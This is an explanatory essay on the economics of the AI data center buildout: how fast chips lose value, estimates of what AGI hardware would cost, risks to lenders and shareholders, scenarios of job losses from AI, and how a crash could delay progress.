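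Buildings and power connections can outlast the delay. Chips make up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's cost, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Alphabet reports that its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centers 7 to 40 years. Someone who buys a bankrupt site in year 4 could therefore fill it with new chips in year 8, but the first owner would have paid for the grid connection and got nothing for it.

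A long rental contract can protect a data center's owner and lender. Deutsche Bank gives the example of 3.6 gigawatts of power stations in Pakistan that burn imported coal. Rooftop solar has pushed their use below 20 percent, but contracts lasting decades oblige the buyer to pay anyway (张). With a similar contract, a data center could stand almost empty and still repay its loan, provided the customer stayed solvent. But many of the customers are AI laboratories that need new investment themselves, so they would be least able to pay when lenders had to rely on the contracts.

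CICC makes a similar calculation for the whole industry and estimates that AI applications must eventually bring in about $1 trillion a year to repay the debt and give investors a 10 percent return. With a profit margin of 50 percent before depreciation, the investment can pay off if the equipment lasts about five years. With a margin below 20 percent, even long-lived equipment would hardly cover the cost of capital. (At 20 percent, it takes $500 of sales to recover the price of $100 of equipment, compared with $200 at 50 percent.) CICC thinks refinancing can give borrowers more time, but they would still need the income to repay their debt.

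### Whether progress makes old chips worth less

Better algorithms let existing chips do more work, so customers need fewer of them for the same job. But more capable models can also do jobs that no earlier model could, which adds demand for chips. Whether total demand rises or falls depends on how much more AI customers buy as its price falls.

Say a chip does e units of AI work an hour, there are K chips, and D measures how much AI work customers want at a given price. If they buy ε percent more work whenever its price falls by 1 percent, and the chips are fully used, the rent for a chip is proportional to

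e^(1 − 1/ε) · (D/K)^(1/ε)

| Effect on a chip's rent | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms become twice as efficient | +41% | No change | −50% |
| Better models double demand | +41% | +100% | +300% |
| The number of chips doubles | −29% | −50% | −75% |

ε is probably above 1 now, because each price cut lets AI take over more work from people and older software. Once AI did nearly all cognitive work, sales could grow only if customers wanted more cognitive work in total as its price fell, and that elasticity is about 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues' model. Better algorithms, which now tend to raise the rent on a chip, would then lower it, and doubling the number of chips would cut the rent by three quarters. The industry could therefore overbuild badly even if AGI arrived and worked.

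The rise of about a third in one-year chip rents suggests that demand has so far grown faster than both efficiency and construction. Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). This is good evidence that chips aren't idle. But a lender can't infer much from a one-year rent about what the same chip will earn in its fourth and fifth years, when most of the cloud company's trouble would come.

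Who pays for the computing also matters. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *真正决定2028年CapEx的，不是Coding，而是RSI*, disputes the common view that capital spending will peak around 2028 because AI has no trillion-dollar use apart from coding. It argues that laboratories buy chips mainly to build better models, and that self-improvement research will keep them buying. Its main example is Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, which plans to have ten times as much computing power within a year. Such research could well keep chips in use. But Nvidia is investing in Safe Superintelligence, so a chip maker is funding part of this demand itself, and research brings in no revenue until it produces something to sell. If investors lost patience, this demand could disappear faster than demand from office workers who use AI every day.

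New chips are another threat to old ones. If a new chip does three times as much work, an old one can rent for at most a third as much, and less if it uses more electricity per task. A shortage of new chips protects the old ones, but a shortage of power can give owners a reason to replace them. If a site already uses all the power it can draw, and new chips do three times as much work per watt, replacing the old chips would triple the site's output. The owner may do best to scrap working chips in the middle of a boom, even if she still owes money on them.

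### Deutsche Bank's price for AGI

*AI boom or doom*, an October 2026 study by Deutsche Bank's research institute, estimates what an AGI training run would require. It assumes a run of 10³⁰ operations, completed in four months on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. This would require about 7.8 million chips, 26 gigawatts of power and about $900 billion in hardware, according to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026). The hardware alone would cost more than the five largest cloud companies' combined capital spending for 2026, which the bank puts at nearly $800 billion. If costs keep falling as they have, the same hardware would cost about $200 billion by 2030, and a single run about $20 billion.

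The $900 billion is the price of hardware that would still exist after the four months, not the cost of one run. In the 2030 figures, a run uses up about a tenth of the hardware's value. At the same ratio, a run today would cost about $90 billion, and the owner would have to earn back the other $810 billion from later runs or paying customers before the chips became outdated.

The estimate also depends on the 10³⁰ figure, which nobody can check. If AGI needed a tenth of that, the hardware would cost roughly $90 billion, less than half of what Alphabet is spending this year. If it needed ten times as much, the hardware would cost about $9 trillion at today's prices, more than any group of companies could pay.

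On the bank's figures, a laboratory that waited until 2030 would pay 78 percent less. But it can't just wait, because a rival might reach AGI first, and because costs fall only if somebody keeps buying chips and paying for research. The bank notes that cloud companies are borrowing more as their capital spending overtakes their operating cash flow. It also expects slow experiments and limited chip supply to hold back self-improvement. A laboratory could therefore have AI that clearly speeds up its research and still run out of money before the research paid for itself.

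Deutsche Bank argues that AI investment can pay off without AGI, and it doesn't predict superintelligence. It reports that companies are adopting AI about three times as fast as they adopted the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing. It expects the AI industry's revenue outside China to exceed $200 billion in 2026, up from less than $1 billion in 2022. To reach CICC's $1 trillion by 2030, revenue would have to grow by about 50 percent a year after 2026, which is demanding but doesn't require AGI. CICC itself estimates that revenue would have to nearly double every year, presumably because it counts only AI applications and starts from a lower figure.

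The bank's argument is therefore reasonable for the industry as a whole. It is less useful to someone who bought shares at a price that already included a chance of AGI. Lenders are also still at risk if companies respond to good revenue by building even more. Deutsche Bank expects the cloud companies to spend over $1 trillion a year by around 2030.

### Adopters and casualties

Superintelligence would also affect companies that have never built a data center. Deutsche Bank expects it to divide nearly all of them into adopters and casualties. As the price of AI work falls toward the cost of computing, a company that still pays people to do the same work can't match its rivals' prices. It has to adopt AI, shrink or close. New companies built around AI may take business from existing ones fastest, because they have no old systems to replace.

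The bank expects the worst damage in large-scale customer service, routine software engineering and freelance creative work. It cites Chegg, an American homework-help company, to show how suddenly the damage can appear. In May 2023 Chegg's managers blamed ChatGPT for slowing growth, and the share price halved in a day. Investors could not have predicted the fall from the shares' past volatility, which was ordinary for a small company.

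Deutsche Bank concludes that holding many different shares may no longer reduce risk, because every company's fate would depend on whether it adopts AI in time. That conclusion seems too strong for shareholders. If half of a portfolio becomes worthless and the other half triples, the investor still gains 50 percent. Diversification would fail to protect her only if the winners gained too little, for example because most of the benefit went to customers or to companies whose shares she can't buy.

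The warning is more convincing for lenders, because even borrowers who do well repay only what they owe. If half of a lender's borrowers are casualties and repay 40 cents on the dollar, and the other half repay in full, the portfolio returns 70 cents on the dollar before interest. Lenders may therefore react early. Deutsche Bank thinks bond investors could identify the casualties before their customers do and charge slow adopters more to borrow, leaving them less money to adopt AI.

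The division may happen slowly. The bank says the best AI agent can still automate only 20 percent of the work on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. It also expects regulation to protect banks, utilities, drug companies and defense firms for some time.

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a more frightening version in a fictional memo written as if in June 2028. In it, companies use AI to cut office jobs, the people they dismiss spend less, and falling sales push other companies to cut costs with still more AI. Software companies default on their loans, and AI shopping agents avoid the fees of delivery apps and card networks. The scenario ends with 10.2 percent unemployment and a 38 percent fall in the S&P 500 (Fortune, 2026). On the next trading day, shares in several of the companies the memo named, including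 DoorDash, American Express and Mastercard, fell by several percent. News about tariffs also unsettled the market that day, so the memo was probably not the only cause.

The memo contained no new facts about AI, which makes the falls hard to interpret. Investors may have neglected a real danger until someone described it vividly, or they may have sold because of a good story. The episode does show that many of them thought AI could succeed and hurt the companies they owned.

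Whether such a spiral could happen depends on what those who gain from AI do with the money. When AI replaces a worker, her wage becomes profit for a company or a lower price for customers. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and shareholders spend 40, moving $1 trillion from wages to profits would cut consumer spending by $500 billion, though company investment or government action could offset the loss. Companies are now investing enormous sums in data centers, so the economy would be most exposed if layoffs continued after construction slowed.

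An optimistic reply, michaelxbloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, has the same start but a different ending. The outcome differs more for the economy than for the companies AI disrupts. AI agents find people better prices, people buy more, and the card networks' revenue recovers because they handle more payments. Still, a software company's shares drop 18 percent in a day, and much of the money middlemen used to earn goes to everyone else.

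Job losses so far lend little support to Citrini's scenario. Fortune cites a March study by Anthropic, which found that AI could in theory handle 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematics and 90 percent in office administration. People used it for only a fraction of that work, and the researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment.

A boom that raised interest rates would also hurt other owners, including some that AI never competes with. Innes (2026), in *Deutsche Bank's 2027 Outlook*, reports that the bank lists higher rates and enormous financing needs among the main risks to investors. If long-term rates rose from 5 to 8 percent, an asset that pays a fixed sum every year for 30 years would lose 27 percent of its value, while one that pays for only five years would lose 8 percent. Warehouses, pipelines and rented houses are closer to the 30-year asset, although their rents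 might rise in a boom and offset some of the loss.

Bonds don't have that protection. A 30-year bond paying 5 percent would lose about a third of its market price, even if its issuer was doing better than ever. Someone who bought such a bond from a cloud company could be right about AI and the borrower and still lose about a third of her money if she had to sell.

### A crash first and AGI later

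Suppose investors stop paying for new data centers in 2027, and AGI arrives in 2032. Most of the chips bought in 2026 would be worn out or outdated by then. Roughly a third of the money went into buildings, power and other long-lived parts, which could still be useful. The companies that built them might no longer own them, because a bank that ends up with an empty data center will often sell it cheaply.

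A crash would slow laboratories down, though they would keep what they had learned. To estimate the delay roughly, suppose a laboratory's effective computing normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from buying more chips and threefold from better methods. If chip purchases then stop growing for two years, the laboratory makes only one year's normal progress in that time, and AGI comes a year late. If the lack of large experiments also slows research, so that better methods add only 50 percent a year, the delay is about 20 months.

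Suppliers could prolong a slowdown in data center construction after a crash. Chipmakers and makers of power equipment need to expect 10 to 30 years of demand before they expand, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, and many of them have lost money on past expansions. In the early 2000s, General Electric, Siemens and others greatly expanded their capacity to make gas turbines because electricity demand seemed about to soar. Demand collapsed, and the excess capacity nearly bankrupted some of them. Cloud companies could persuade cautious suppliers to expand by paying more, since these parts are a fairly small share of a data center's cost. After a crash, though, cloud companies would have less money to do this, and suppliers would have another reason to be cautious.

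The crash could also be abrupt. Foreigners put more than $400 billion into American shares in the second quarter of 2026, far more than in any earlier quarter. Zhao reports that Deutsche Bank warned this private money could leave quickly if AI's business model failed.

Some effects would work in the other direction. Chips already in data centers would keep running as long as they earned more than their electricity cost, and lower rents would make experiments cheaper for any laboratory that still had cash. That would favor Google, which can pay for research from advertising revenue, over a laboratory that depends on new investment. Governments might also step in, particularly if they thought China was about to take the lead.

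The length of the delay would depend mostly on how much AI research was already automated. If AI systems could make progress with small experiments on existing chips, a crash might delay progress by only months, and shareholders who sold in the panic would miss the recovery. If progress required ever larger training runs, it would have to wait until investors were willing to pay for them again.
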